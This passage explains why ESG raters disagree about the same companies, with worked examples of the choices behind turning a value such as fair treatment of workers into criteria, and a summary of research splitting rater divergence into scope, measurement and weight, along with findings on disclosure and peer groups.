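# ESG rating disagreement and the translation of personal values into machine criteria

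## How a value becomes a score

An ESG rating is a score or grade for a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, or for its exposure to risks from those areas. The environmental part includes carbon emissions and water use, the social part includes working conditions and human rights, and the governance part includes corruption and board independence. Investors use these ratings to choose shares and bonds. Different raters, the organisations that issue the ratings, often give the same company very different scores.

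Disagreement among ESG raters is useful evidence on a more general problem, which is how to translate a value stated in ordinary words into criteria that decide particular cases. Nobody can sort a list of companies by the value "companies should treat workers decently" until someone has decided what counts as decent treatment, what evidence would show it and how much of it is enough. People have begun to leave such translations to AI systems by asking them to shop or invest in line with the user's principles. ESG raters have been doing similar work for about forty years, across thousands of companies, and researchers can compare the results.

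### Who makes the ratings and who pays for them

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) traces the ESG rating business to 1983, when the rater Eiris opened, and to the founding of Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD) in the United States in 1990. Faith-based organisations were among the early customers. As sustainable investing grew, large financial data companies bought the pioneers. MSCI, best known for its stock market indices, bought KLD in 2010. Morningstar bought 40% of Sustainalytics in 2017, and in 2019 Moody's bought Vigeo-Eiris and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM. The consultancy G&A Institute's October 2026 guide to the leading providers covers MSCI, Morningstar Sustainalytics, S&P Global, FTSE Russell, ISS STOXX, Bloomberg and LSEG. The OECD's *Overview of regulatory frameworks for capital market service providers* puts 2023 revenues from ESG ratings and data at probably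 a little over $1.5 billion, which is modest by financial standards.

Most ESG raters charge investors. *Who should pay for ESG ratings?* (Lovo and Olivier, 2025) cites a 2022 survey by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, in which about two thirds of raters charged investors and one third charged the companies they rate. Credit raters, who judge whether a borrower will repay, charge the borrower instead. The published version of the paper (Lovo and Olivier, 2026) explains the difference with a mathematical model, in which a published rating raises a company's expected share price by reducing uncertainty for the investors who care about what it covers. Every investor cares about repayment, so a borrower gains a lot from a credit rating and will pay for one. Only some investors care about ESG conduct, so a company gains less from an ESG rating, and the rater usually earns more by selling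 to those investors directly, unless they are numerous or the company is already very green.

Charging investors removes the temptation to flatter a paying company, but the OECD points out that raters then come under pressure to cover as many companies as possible, even where the data are poor. An investor who would have to sell a holding after a bad rating may also prefer a good one.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), banks, fund managers and insurers use the ratings as a reference for a company's sustainability performance and for the risks and opportunities it faces. Berg found in *Aggregate Confusion and the Challenge of ESG Measurement* that, in the United States, only MSCI's ratings correlate with mutual funds' holdings.

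### Risk to the company or effect on the world

An ESG rating can measure either the risk that environmental, social or governance problems pose to a company's profits or the company's effect on the world, depending on which of the two purposes it serves. Berg uses the example of water stress at a Nestlé bottling plant. In a dry region, a shortage could halt production and hurt Nestlé's profits, and the plant may also use up water that people nearby need. But a plant with a secure legal claim on a scarce source poses little risk to its owner and may still do a lot of harm.

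Two of the best-known raters measure financial risk. MSCI (2026) wrote that its ratings have "one purpose", to measure a company's resilience to financially material risks. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) measure how far ESG factors put a company's economic value at risk. This affects how they score the treatment of workers. Under MSCI's (2022) guide for rated companies, a company's exposure on labour management is high if much of its business is labour-intensive and it operates in countries with a history of labour unrest. Morningstar Sustainalytics groups recruitment, diversity and labour relations under "Human Capital" because they all bear on attracting and keeping qualified employees. A company that mistreats people it can easily replace, in a country where strikes are rare, could in principle do better on such measures than its workers would expect.

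The same letter grade can mean different things. MSCI grades companies from AAA to CCC, where AAA means that a company manages financially relevant ESG risks well compared with others in its industry. A credit rater's AAA means that default is very unlikely. A saver who sees AAA on a fund's fact sheet might reasonably give it a third meaning, that the companies in the fund behave well.

The EU regulation, which applies from 2 July 2026 according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, requires raters to disclose whether a rating covers financial risk, effect on the world or both, but lets them choose their method. Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation* that the United Kingdom's regime for raters takes effect on 29 June 2028.

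### One instruction, five choices

Suppose an investor gives the instruction "do not invest in companies that treat their workers badly". Somebody then has to choose attributes, choose indicators, set weights, set a threshold and decide how to act. Two sensible people could part ways at any of these points and end up excluding different companies. (The companies without names below are invented.)

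An attribute is an aspect of conduct to judge. MSCI's method for tracking corporate controversies (2023) divides labour into child labour, unions and collective bargaining, discrimination, relations between management and staff, health and safety, and labour standards in the supply chain. An investor who considers only a company's own employees would keep a clothing brand that pays its shop staff well but buys from dangerous factories, while one who also considers suppliers' workers would exclude it.

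The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Two companies* (2006) announced that Norway's state pension fund, one of the largest investors in the world, would exclude Walmart for serious or systematic violations of human and labour rights. The fund readmitted the retailer in 2019, which Bloomberg's *Walmart Is Now Ethical Enough for Norway’s $1 Trillion Wealth Fund* attributed to better monitoring of suppliers. The fund's ethics council had also looked at Walmart's own staff. In a passage that the Norwegian pension company KLP quotes, the council found no remaining grounds to claim that Walmart systematically discriminated against groups of employees, employed minors unlawfully or forced people to work without pay. An investor concerned only with suppliers' workers, or only with Walmart's own staff, could have decided on part of this evidence, possibly at a different date.

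The rater next chooses indicators, the observable quantities used to measure an attribute. Berg and colleagues give the example of two raters who assess labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of labour-related court cases. A supermarket chain that employs students will have high turnover but perhaps no lawsuits. An engineering firm's staff may stay for decades because their pensions depend on it, yet regularly sue the firm. The supermarket would be excluded if the indicator were turnover, and the engineering firm if it were court cases.

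Real companies give mixed signals too. MSCI analysts discussing Kroger, an American supermarket chain that had a strike, noted that it had better labour policies than its competitors and that unions covered about 66% of its workforce. Kroger therefore looks like a worse employer when judged by strikes than by union coverage. Even a single indicator can be read in opposite ways. Some companies have told MSCI that having no union is a sign of good labour management, but MSCI gives a higher score for a higher unionisation rate. It says it takes no position on the merits of unions and uses the rate "as a proxy" for basic employee rights and benefits. Sometimes the choice of indicator depends on what data exist. Berg explains in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* that when a company does not publish a figure, such as the number of women in management, raters look for a stand-in that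 may not match what the company does.

Weights determine how much each attribute counts toward the total. Suppose an investor scores two companies from 0 to 10 on pay and on safety, with 10 the best, and excludes any company whose total is below 5.

| Company | Pay | Safety | Total with 70% on pay | Total with 70% on safety | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining company | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2 |
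| Care-home chain | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

The investor excludes the care homes and keeps the mine if pay has most of the weight, and does the reverse if safety does. Both totals are weighted averages, so a good score on one attribute makes up for a bad score on another, and not everyone will accept that high wages make up for deaths underground. The alternative is to judge each company by its worst score, which excludes both. MSCI does something like this with controversies, basing a company's overall flag on its lowest-scoring item. For its main ratings, it uses weighted averages, with weights that differ by industry. MSCI says these weights depend on how much the industry affects the environment or society compared with other industries, and on how soon the risk is likely to occur.

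The threshold is the point at which treatment becomes bad enough to exclude a company. It can be the same for every company or relative to an industry, and the two large raters differ on this. MSCI grades companies relative to their industry peers. Morningstar Sustainalytics uses risk categories that are meant to have the same meaning in every industry, so that an investor can compare a bank with an oil company. Imagine a meat-packing company that scores 4 out of 10 on its treatment of workers and is the best in its industry, and a software company that scores 6 and is the worst in its own. A fixed cut-off at 5 excludes the meat packer, while a rule that drops the worst company in each industry excludes the software company instead, even though it treats its workers better. The case for the relative rule is that it gives every industry a reason to improve and doesn't shut whole industries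 out of a portfolio. But it fits the instruction less well, since the investor asked about companies that treat workers badly, not those that treat them worse than their competitors do.

No outside authority sets the threshold for excluding a company. The Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* explains that, under the Norwegian fund's guidelines, the threshold should not be deduced directly from international standards on business and human rights. When the ethics council recommended readmitting Walmart, it accepted that problems might remain at the company but judged that they were no longer serious enough to call for exclusion.

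The remaining step is to choose an action. "Do not invest" leaves a choice for an investor who already owns the shares, who can sell them or keep them and press the company to change. The Norwegian fund's ethics council advised it to sell its holding in the French group Bolloré, but the fund chose talks instead, according to IPE's *NBIM opts for talks with Bolloré despite own council’s divestment advice*. More recently, Norway changed this step for the whole fund without changing the others. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* describes interim guidelines under which the council still passes on information about companies by the same criteria but no longer advises on exclusion. Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund, now takes up these cases as part of its work as an owner. A company that might have been removed under the old procedure can therefore stay in the portfolio,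 although the judgement of its conduct is the same.

### Reliability, validity and the contrast with credit ratings

Reliability is the degree to which different measurers, or repeated measurements, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, MSCI looks at how often companies survey their employees. It regards once a year as best practice and typically classes any other regular interval as "sporadically". Two analysts with the same documents should nearly always agree, so the indicator is reliable. Its validity as a measure of how a company treats its workers is doubtful, because a company can run a survey every year and ignore the results. Scores for written policies have the same weakness, which is one reason raters combine them with evidence on outcomes. The OECD describes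 a related problem with overall ratings, which may be higher for companies that disclose more, or that have the staff to fill in long questionnaires quickly, regardless of their conduct.

Agreement among raters would therefore not show that they were right. We can learn more from disagreement, but only if the raters are trying to measure the same thing. If two raters both try to measure the treatment of workers, and one ranks a company near the top while the other ranks it near the bottom, at least one of them is wrong. But if one measures financial risk and the other measures harm, both may be right.

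Credit ratings agree far more closely than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit ratings at 0.99, where 1 means they move in perfect step, against an average of 0.54 for the six ESG raters they studied. They give two reasons. Creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability of default, while ESG performance rests on values that vary between people and change over time. Companies also report their finances under standards that have converged over a century, whereas ESG reporting is new and often voluntary.

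A third probable reason is that credit raters eventually find out how good their ratings were, because borrowers either default or don't. According to the OECD, South Africa requires credit raters to publish the past performance of their rating categories. No event comparable to default reveals that a company has been treating its workers badly. Even so, credit raters can agree and still be wrong, as they were about many American mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

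### The same choices for an AI agent

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and follows written instructions. An agent is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as buying, investing or voting. An agent given the instruction about badly treated workers faces all five choices before it can place an order. The user can make them in a longer instruction, but that requires a view on matters such as how to weigh turnover against court cases. Otherwise the agent makes them, either by writing out criteria or by judging companies one at a time, which leaves the criteria implicit in its verdicts. It could also look up an existing ESG rating, but it would then be adopting the rater's choices. If it chose only companies with a high grade from MSCI, it would be selecting for good management of financial risk relative to industry peers, although the user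 had asked about the treatment of workers.

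## Comparing six raters' scores of the same companies

In *Do ratings of firms converge?*, Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016) made the first broad comparison of ESG raters. They compared six raters, including KLD, and found that the ratings agreed poorly. They explained that raters have different ideas of what counts as responsible conduct, and may measure it differently even when they share an idea. But the researchers had only a small part of the indicators behind the ratings, so they could not tell how much each reason contributed.

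An investor who wants a value translated into criteria can remove most of the disagreement between raters by stating a definition, if the raters disagree mainly about definitions. Stating one will help much less if they disagree about how well the same company does on the same attribute.

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg and colleagues estimated the proportions using the full set of indicators from KLD, MSCI, Sustainalytics, Moody's, S&P Global and Refinitiv (now part of LSEG). Their main data come from 2014, when all six had rated the same 924 companies, more than in any other year. These companies had higher ratings on average than each rater's full list, so the comparison leaves out many poor performers. KLD published only strengths and weaknesses, with no overall rating, so the researchers subtracted the number of weaknesses from the number of strengths, as most academic studies do.

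The raters also use different scales, so the researchers converted all the ratings to a common one, on which 0 is the average score and 1 is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above it.

### How far apart the raters are

The correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.54. The highest was 0.71, between Sustainalytics and Moody's, and the lowest was 0.38, between MSCI and each of S&P Global and Refinitiv. The average was 0.53 for the environmental part of the ratings, 0.42 for the social part, which includes the treatment of workers, and only 0.30 for governance. In the 2020 version of the paper, however, Berg and colleagues show that the governance scores of Moody's, S&P Global and Refinitiv correlated with one another at 0.76 or more, while KLD's had practically no relation to theirs.

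The researchers also computed Krippendorff's alpha, a single measure of reliability for any number of raters. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For the six raters, alpha was 0.55. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, prefers values above 0.8 and regards 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. By that standard, the six ratings together are too inconsistent to establish how good a company's ESG conduct is.

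Raters can disagree widely about a single company. A score of +1.5 put a company in Sustainalytics's top tenth, but other raters placed some companies with that score below average.

An investor who decided in 2014 to buy only companies that all six raters put in their best fifth would have had just 15 to choose from, among them Allianz, BMW and Philips, although a fifth of the sample is 184 companies. Another 23, including Expedia and Ralph Lauren, were in the worst fifth for all six. If the raters had scored companies independently and at random, the expected number on either list would be well below one. The ratings therefore contain some shared information. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also conclude that the ratings contain a signal despite the noise, especially in how the scores relate to stock returns.

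The six raters agreed more about the worst companies than about the best. Berg and colleagues compared the overlap in the raters' rankings with the overlap between simulated raters whose correlation they knew. Among the worst-rated fifth, the overlap was what they would expect from raters correlated at 0.7 to 0.8. When they widened the group to all but the best companies, the overlap was closer to that of raters correlated at 0.4. This is mildly encouraging for someone who only wants to avoid the worst companies. However, some of the agreement could come from low disclosure, which the OECD suspects lowers ratings regardless of a company's conduct.

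### Dividing a disagreement into three parts

Raters break conduct down in incompatible ways. In the 2014 data, Moody's had 38 indicators and Refinitiv 282. Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators from the six raters by the attribute each one describes. They created a category for each attribute that at least two raters covered, which produced 64 categories. The water category, for example, has 11 indicators, including one from Refinitiv on water recycling and one from MSCI on managing water stress. An indicator that only one rater used, such as Refinitiv's on income growth, got its own category outside the 64. Ten categories had indicators from all six raters, including labour practices, health and safety, and supply chains. Only three raters covered taxes.

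A company's score in a category is the average of the rater's indicators for it in that category. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each category counts towards a rater's overall rating, finding the non-negative weights that best reproduce the overall ratings from the category scores. The regression explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and 90% to 99% for the other five raters. The fit is weaker for MSCI mainly because it changes its weights from industry to industry. Within single industries, the fit was well above 90%.

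The estimated weights differ a lot between raters. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk management, product safety and remuneration, while Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Labour practices had a weight of 0.153 at Moody's and 0.005 at Sustainalytics, whose highest weight was 0.253, for supply chains.

With scores and weights in hand, the researchers could split the difference between any two ratings of a company. Call the raters A and B. Let $C_{Aj}$ be A's score for the company in category $j$ and $w_{Aj}$ the weight A gives that category, and likewise for B. Let $w^*_j$ be a joint weight, which comes from fitting one set of weights to both raters at once on the categories they share. The difference between the ratings is then the sum of three parts:

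$$\text{Scope} = \sum_{\text{only A}} w_{Aj}C_{Aj} - \sum_{\text{only B}} w_{Bj}C_{Bj}$$

$$\text{Measurement} = \sum_{\text{shared}} w^*_j\,(C_{Aj} - C_{Bj})$$

$$\text{Weight} = \sum_{\text{shared}} \left[(w_{Aj} - w^*_j)\,C_{Aj} - (w_{Bj} - w^*_j)\,C_{Bj}\right]$$

Scope divergence comes from categories that only one of the two raters uses. Measurement divergence is the difference that would remain on the shared categories if both raters used the same weights. Weight divergence is the remainder, which arises because the two raters' weights differ from the joint weights in different ways.

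In a made-up example, two raters score a brewery. Both score labour, only Rater A scores lobbying, and only Rater B scores taxes. The joint weight for labour is 0.5.

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | +1.0 | 0.6 | -0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | -1.0 | 0.4 | none | none |
| Taxes | none | none | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Overall rating** | **0.2** | | **0.1** | |

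Rater A's rating is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (-1.0) = 0.2, and Rater B's is 0.4 × (-0.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. The ratings differ by only 0.1, so the raters seem to agree about the brewery. The three parts are:

- Scope: 0.4 × (-1.0) - 0.6 × 0.5 = -0.7
- Measurement: 0.5 × (1.0 - (-0.5)) = +0.75
- Weight: (0.6 - 0.5) × 1.0 - (0.4 - 0.5) × (-0.5) = +0.05

The differences between Rater A's and Rater B's scores for the brewery add up to only 0.1 because two large differences nearly cancel. Rater A considers the brewery a good employer with bad lobbying habits, while Rater B considers it a bad employer that pays its taxes. An investor who cares about workers would get opposite answers from the two raters but couldn't tell that from the overall ratings.

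To go from one company to the whole sample, the researchers looked at how each part varies across companies. The share of a part is its covariance with the total difference (a measure of how far the two move together), divided by the variance of the total difference. The three shares always add up to 100%. Suppose the same two raters also score an airline and an insurer:

| Company | Scope | Measurement | Weight | Total difference |
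|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery | -0.70 | +0.75 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Airline | +0.50 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.90 |
| Insurer | +0.20 | -1.15 | -0.05 | -1.00 |
| **Share** | **10%** | **87%** | **3%** | **100%** |

Scope's share is only 10%, although it moves the ratings by almost 0.5 on average. For the brewery and the insurer, it reduces the total difference. A part can therefore have large effects and still get a small share, if other differences offset those effects. Its share can even be negative if it reduces the total difference often enough.

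### Measurement contributes more than half

Averaged over the 15 pairs of raters, 56% of the divergence came from measurement, where two raters scored the same company differently in the same category. Scope contributed 38% and weight 6%.

The pairs that differ from the average mostly do so for understandable reasons. Scope contributed 81% of the divergence between KLD and MSCI, and measurement only 17%. MSCI owns KLD, and the two ratings probably draw on very similar data but cover different attributes. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both have long lists of indicators and share most categories, so scope contributed just 12% of their divergence, while weight contributed 22%, its largest share for any pair. Moody's and Refinitiv seem to have similar ideas of what ESG is about, and nearly four fifths of their divergence came from measurement.

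In all five pairs that include MSCI, scope was the largest part of the disagreement. This is because MSCI alone uses what it calls exposure scores, indicators of how relevant an issue is to a particular company. They work much like weights that change from company to company, but the method counts them as scope because no other rater has them. The ten pairs without MSCI average roughly 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight, so the overall average mixes two rather different situations.

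Ratings of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold were among the most divergent in the sample. Refinitiv gave it 0.52, about half a standard deviation above average, and KLD gave it -1.10. Berg and colleagues attributed 0.77 of the gap of about 1.6 to measurement, 0.42 to weight and 0.41 to scope.

Refinitiv scored Barrick far higher than KLD did on remuneration, which accounted for about a third of the gap, more than any other item. KLD also scored Barrick lower on business ethics, though higher on indigenous rights. Only Refinitiv considered resource efficiency and the board, which raised Barrick's score, and taxes, which lowered it. Different weights for biodiversity and toxic spills widened the gap further. An investor with this breakdown could look into Barrick's remuneration directly, or ignore the dispute over it if remuneration was not a concern.

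The raters' weights differ by a fairly large amount, but their share is only 6% because these differences tend to offset others. In the 2020 version, which reports the average size of each part instead of its share, measurement moved ratings by 0.54 standard deviations, scope by 0.48 and weight by 0.34.

The same version includes a more direct test of how much a shared definition would help. The researchers rebuilt the ratings so that each pair of raters used only their common categories, and then so that they used the same weights as well. After a correction for the smaller spread of the rebuilt ratings, the average correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.63, with most of the gain coming from the common scope. An investor who told two raters exactly which attributes to consider and how much each should count could expect roughly this improvement. The ratings would still agree far less than credit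 ratings do.

### Disagreement about workers and about plain facts

Raters agree less about single categories than about the overall rating. Different raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for the environmental part as a whole. Berg and colleagues suggest that errors in separate categories may cancel when a rater combines the categories, or that a rater may be strict in one category and lenient in another.

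This is a problem for an investor with one specific concern. The correlations below are from the 2014 data, for the categories closest to the treatment of workers.

| Category | Average correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Employee development | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Health and safety | 0.30 | -0.16 | 0.73 |
| Labour practices | 0.24 | -0.14 | 0.54 |
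| Collective bargaining | 0.18 | -0.04 | 0.59 |
| Human rights | 0.10 | -0.08 | 0.42 |

Both values of 0.73 are for KLD and MSCI, which have the same owner. On these figures, labour scores were much less reliable than overall ESG ratings, though an investor might expect the opposite because labour is a narrower subject.

On health and safety, companies that Sustainalytics rated higher tended to get slightly lower scores from Moody's, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlations do not show why, but the raters may be measuring different things. Companies in dangerous industries tend to have more accidents and also more elaborate safety programmes, so a rater that counts accidents and one that counts programmes could rank the same companies in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

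Scores were more negatively correlated on lobbying (-0.28 between Sustainalytics and Moody's) and indigenous rights (-0.46 between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv). An investor who switched between either pair of raters on these issues would, on average, move towards companies that the previous rater had scored low.

The raters disagreed even on facts that seem to need no judgement. The UN Global Compact is a voluntary pact in which companies commit to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and its membership list is public. Sustainalytics' and Refinitiv's scores for membership still correlated at 0.92 rather than 1. Their scores for whether a company's board chair and chief executive are different people correlated at only 0.59. The raters may have collected the information at different times, or treated a chair who used to be chief executive differently.

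### The rater effect

Some of the measurement divergence follows a pattern. A rater that scores a company highly on water, for example, is more likely to score it highly on labour too. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect. Psychologists know it as the halo effect, from studies of how managers appraise their staff.

To estimate the size of the rater effect, the researchers took the scores in the categories that all six raters cover and tested how much of the variation they could predict. The company alone accounted for 22%. Allowing each company a different typical score in each category, so that it could do well on water and badly on labour, raised this to 47%. Adding which rater had scored which company raised it to 62%. This last increase, about 15% of the variation, is the rater effect. It measures a rater's overall leaning for or against a particular company, after allowing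 for the six raters' combined view of that company in each category.

A second test measured how few categories are needed to reproduce a rater's overall rating. If scores in different categories move together, a few categories are enough. A tenth of the categories accounted for 75% of the variation in the overall rating at S&P Global, 63% at Refinitiv, and only 13% at MSCI, so the effect seems much weaker at MSCI.

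The cause is uncertain. Raters often assign analysts to companies rather than to attributes, so one analyst's general impression of a company could affect all its scores. S&P Global told the researchers that the cause could also be a rule about missing answers. Some raters rule out a good score on any question that a company leaves unanswered in their questionnaire, whatever its actual conduct, so a company that ignores the questionnaire gets low scores throughout.

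Either way, a labour score may partly reflect things unrelated to labour. The rater effect also limits what an investor can gain by averaging several raters. Averaging works well against random errors, which tend to cancel, but it is less reliable here because the discrepancies follow patterns specific to each rater and company. Researchers can look for the same effect in any scorer that judges several attributes of one company, including a language model.

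### How firm the finding is

The split between scope, measurement and weight divergence depends on how the researchers drew their 64 categories, which fall somewhere between two extremes. If they had treated only identical indicators as comparable, the raters would have had nothing in common and all the divergence would have counted as scope. If they had put every indicator into a single ESG category, all the divergence would have counted as measurement.

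Berg and colleagues use the choice between employee turnover and court cases to illustrate measurement divergence. Yet their list makes employee turnover a separate category, because two raters had an indicator for it. When only one rater in a pair looks at turnover, their method therefore records a difference in scope, although under their example it would be a difference in measurement.

To check that their own judgement had not driven the result, the researchers repeated the analysis with 26 broader categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, an American body that sets standards for company reporting. Measurement's contribution rose modestly to 60%, as expected with broader categories. The choice of categories, within a reasonable range, does not seem to change the ranking of the three parts.

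Under a different method of calculation, scope matters as much as measurement. Berg and colleagues predicted one rater's ratings from another's, then added variables that stand for scope, measurement and weight. The prediction accounted for 34% of the variation on average without these variables and 84% with all three. The three overlap, so the improvement from each depends on the order in which they are added. Scope and measurement each added between 14 and 35 percentage points, and weight added between 1 and 4. Weight contributes least under both methods, so that conclusion is better supported than the claim that measurement contributes most.

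Some smaller assumptions could also affect the results. The researchers set a category score to zero when a rater had no data on a company, which treats missing data as poor performance. KLD gives no overall rating, so its weights reflect the formula academics use to add up its strengths and weaknesses.

What Berg and colleagues call measurement divergence can involve values as well as data. In the published paper, they describe it as disagreement about the underlying data and regard it as more troubling than differences of scope or weight, which they accept as legitimate differences of opinion. But their definition also covers raters who choose different indicators. Their earlier version gives the example of gender equality, which a rater could judge by the share of women on the board or by the pay gap across the workforce. Someone who cares mainly about ordinary employees has a reason to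 prefer the pay gap, since it concerns everyone at the company rather than a few people at the top, and better data would not settle that choice.

The 56% therefore combines errors, gaps in the data and different views of what an attribute consists of, so it does not estimate how often raters get facts wrong. The imperfect correlations on Global Compact membership and on separate chairs show that some of the disagreement concerns facts. How much is unclear, because most raters do not share their raw data. Berg and colleagues also oppose making all raters use one standard method, because this would entrench an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

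A company's score also depends on which companies the rater chooses to compare it with. In *Peer Groups Matter*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) studied 1,742 companies that MSCI, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics all rated between 2013 and 2019. These raters score companies relative to their industry, but they define industries differently. Refinitiv puts British American Tobacco under food and beverages, while MSCI puts it under tobacco. S&P Global also has a tobacco industry, but in 2014 it contained nine companies, while MSCI's had 36 peers. S&P Global ranked Barrick first among 26 companies in metals and mining, and MSCI ranked it third among 12 in precious metals.

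To estimate the size of this effect, Kim and colleagues took indicators for which both Refinitiv and S&P Global supply raw figures and simulated how each rater would score them. When the raw figures were nearly the same, differences in industries and peer groups produced about 30% of the divergence between industries, almost eight times as much as measurement did. When the raw figures differed substantially, for example because one rater used total emissions and the other used emissions per unit of revenue, peer groups contributed about half as much as measurement. The simulation covers only two raters and a limited set of companies, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

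In the actual ratings, the effect was smaller for individual companies. Differences in how raters treat whole industries accounted for 4.68% of the variation in overall scores, about a fifth as much as differences over particular companies. For environmental scores they accounted for 10.04%, about half as much as company-level differences. In 2014 MSCI gave metal mining an average score of -1.14 and S&P Global gave it +0.12, although Kim and colleagues had expected raters to agree fairly well on this industry, where the environmental data are relatively standardised. The averages for securities firms, whose business is less transparent, were much closer, at -0.16 and -0.29. Two raters can thus agree on the attribute, the indicator and the figure, and still give a company different scores because they compare it with different companies.

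Finally, the data are old. Berg and colleagues repeated their analysis for 2017 without KLD and again found that measurement contributed most to the disagreement. The average correlation among the five remaining raters was about 0.57 in 2014 and 0.54 in 2017, so the ratings had not converged, although the set of companies had changed. Kim and colleagues' data stop in 2019 because Sustainalytics supplied the older version of its rating only until then. That version assessed a company's overall ESG performance, whereas the current one assesses unmanaged risk. Repeating the analysis with today's ratings would therefore compare partly different products, and changes in company disclosure and regulation since 2017 could also have changed how much each source contributes to the disagreement.

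## What widens or narrows the disagreement between raters

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that the more a company disclosed about its ESG conduct, the more its ESG raters disagreed. The version published in 2022 came to the same conclusion. If raters disagreed because they knew too little about companies, more disclosure could reduce the disagreement. This seems to happen with credit ratings, since credit raters disagree more often about companies that reveal little.

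### More disclosure, more disagreement

The researchers compared ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, whose ESG business later became Refinitiv. Their data cover 5,637 companies in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016. They put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ratings a company received for a given year, which averaged 12.3 points. Thomson Reuters and MSCI differed most, by 19.7 points on average.

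The measure of disclosure was a Bloomberg score that runs from 0.1, for a company that publishes minimal ESG data, to 100, for one that publishes every item Bloomberg collects. When a company's disclosure score rose by one standard deviation (15 points), disagreement about the company rose by 1.41 points, or about 11% of the average. This estimate compares each company with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain it. The effect came mainly from environmental and social disclosure. Governance disclosure made little difference, perhaps because governance codes have led raters to a common view of good governance.

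Christensen and colleagues think disclosure can widen disagreement mainly because of how raters handle missing data. Some analysts told them that they assume poor performance when a company says nothing about an issue that matters in its industry. If hardly any company in the industry reports on the issue, raters probably assume average performance. Raters who follow the same rules of thumb will agree. Once a company publishes figures, raters must decide which to use and whether they are good or bad. A company that reports only its rate of injuries leading to lost working time gives every rater the same figure. If it also reports deaths, lost days and compensation claims, raters can choose different figures.

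The software company Workday, for example, expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages for 2015. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental and social scores. MSCI raised the social score but lowered the environmental one, and Sustainalytics raised the social score and left the environmental score unchanged.

Ratings can become more accurate even as raters disagree more. Suppose a company's safety record would deserve 55 points if raters knew everything about it. While the company publishes nothing, two raters each give it 30. It then publishes its injury rate and its number of deaths. One rater gives it 60 based on the injury rate, and the other gives it 45 based on the deaths. The raters now differ by 15 points, but both scores are closer to 55 than before.

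The link between disclosure and disagreement may not be causal. Companies mostly choose what to publish, and one that moves into a riskier business might publish more and become harder to rate at the same time. A company with contradictory ratings might also publish more to try to clear them up. The researchers therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory. Disagreement about the affected companies rose afterwards, relative to other companies, and had not started to rise in the year before. The researchers advise caution about this test because many of the affected companies come from a few countries and some of the laws had little effect.

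Another difficulty is that the study did not equalise the spread of each rater's scores. The standard deviation was 24.5 points for Thomson Reuters and 9.8 for Sustainalytics. A company one standard deviation below each rater's average has the same relative standing with both, but scores roughly 26 from Thomson Reuters and 47 from Sustainalytics. This could help explain why the study found the most disagreement about companies with low average ratings, whereas *Aggregate Confusion*, which compared rankings, found more agreement about the worst companies than about the best. It could also explain some of the disclosure effect, if publishing more moves Thomson Reuters' scores further than the other raters'.

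How a company reports may affect rater disagreement, as well as how much it reports. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022) describes research in which raters agreed more about companies that followed the Global Reporting Initiative's framework for sustainability reports at an advanced level. The article attributes this to reporting that organises the information and puts it in context. The two findings are compatible if extra figures give raters more to disagree about and a clear structure limits this. However, disagreement about Workday increased even though its longer report followed the same framework.

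### Policies are easier to agree on than outcomes

In a summary of their later work for the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, Christensen and colleagues divide raters' indicators into inputs and outcomes. Inputs are efforts a company makes, such as having a diversity policy, and outcomes are results, such as the percentage of women among its employees. Raters disagreed more about outcomes than inputs, and greater disclosure widened the disagreement over outcomes in particular.

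A rater can usually check whether a policy exists by reading a document. But if 30% of a company's employees are women, the rater still has to decide whether that is good, and the answer may differ between a building firm and a retailer.

Policies are therefore more reliable indicators than outcomes, though often less valid. Christensen and colleagues worry that disagreement over outcomes will push raters towards inputs, which would let companies earn good ratings for initiatives that change nothing. Most ESG measurement has covered activities rather than outcomes, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG*.

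### Past scores that change later

An investor can test a set of criteria by applying it to old ratings and seeing which companies it would have picked. This works only if the database still holds the ratings investors saw at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2020), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv had made widespread changes to its historical scores and was still making them.

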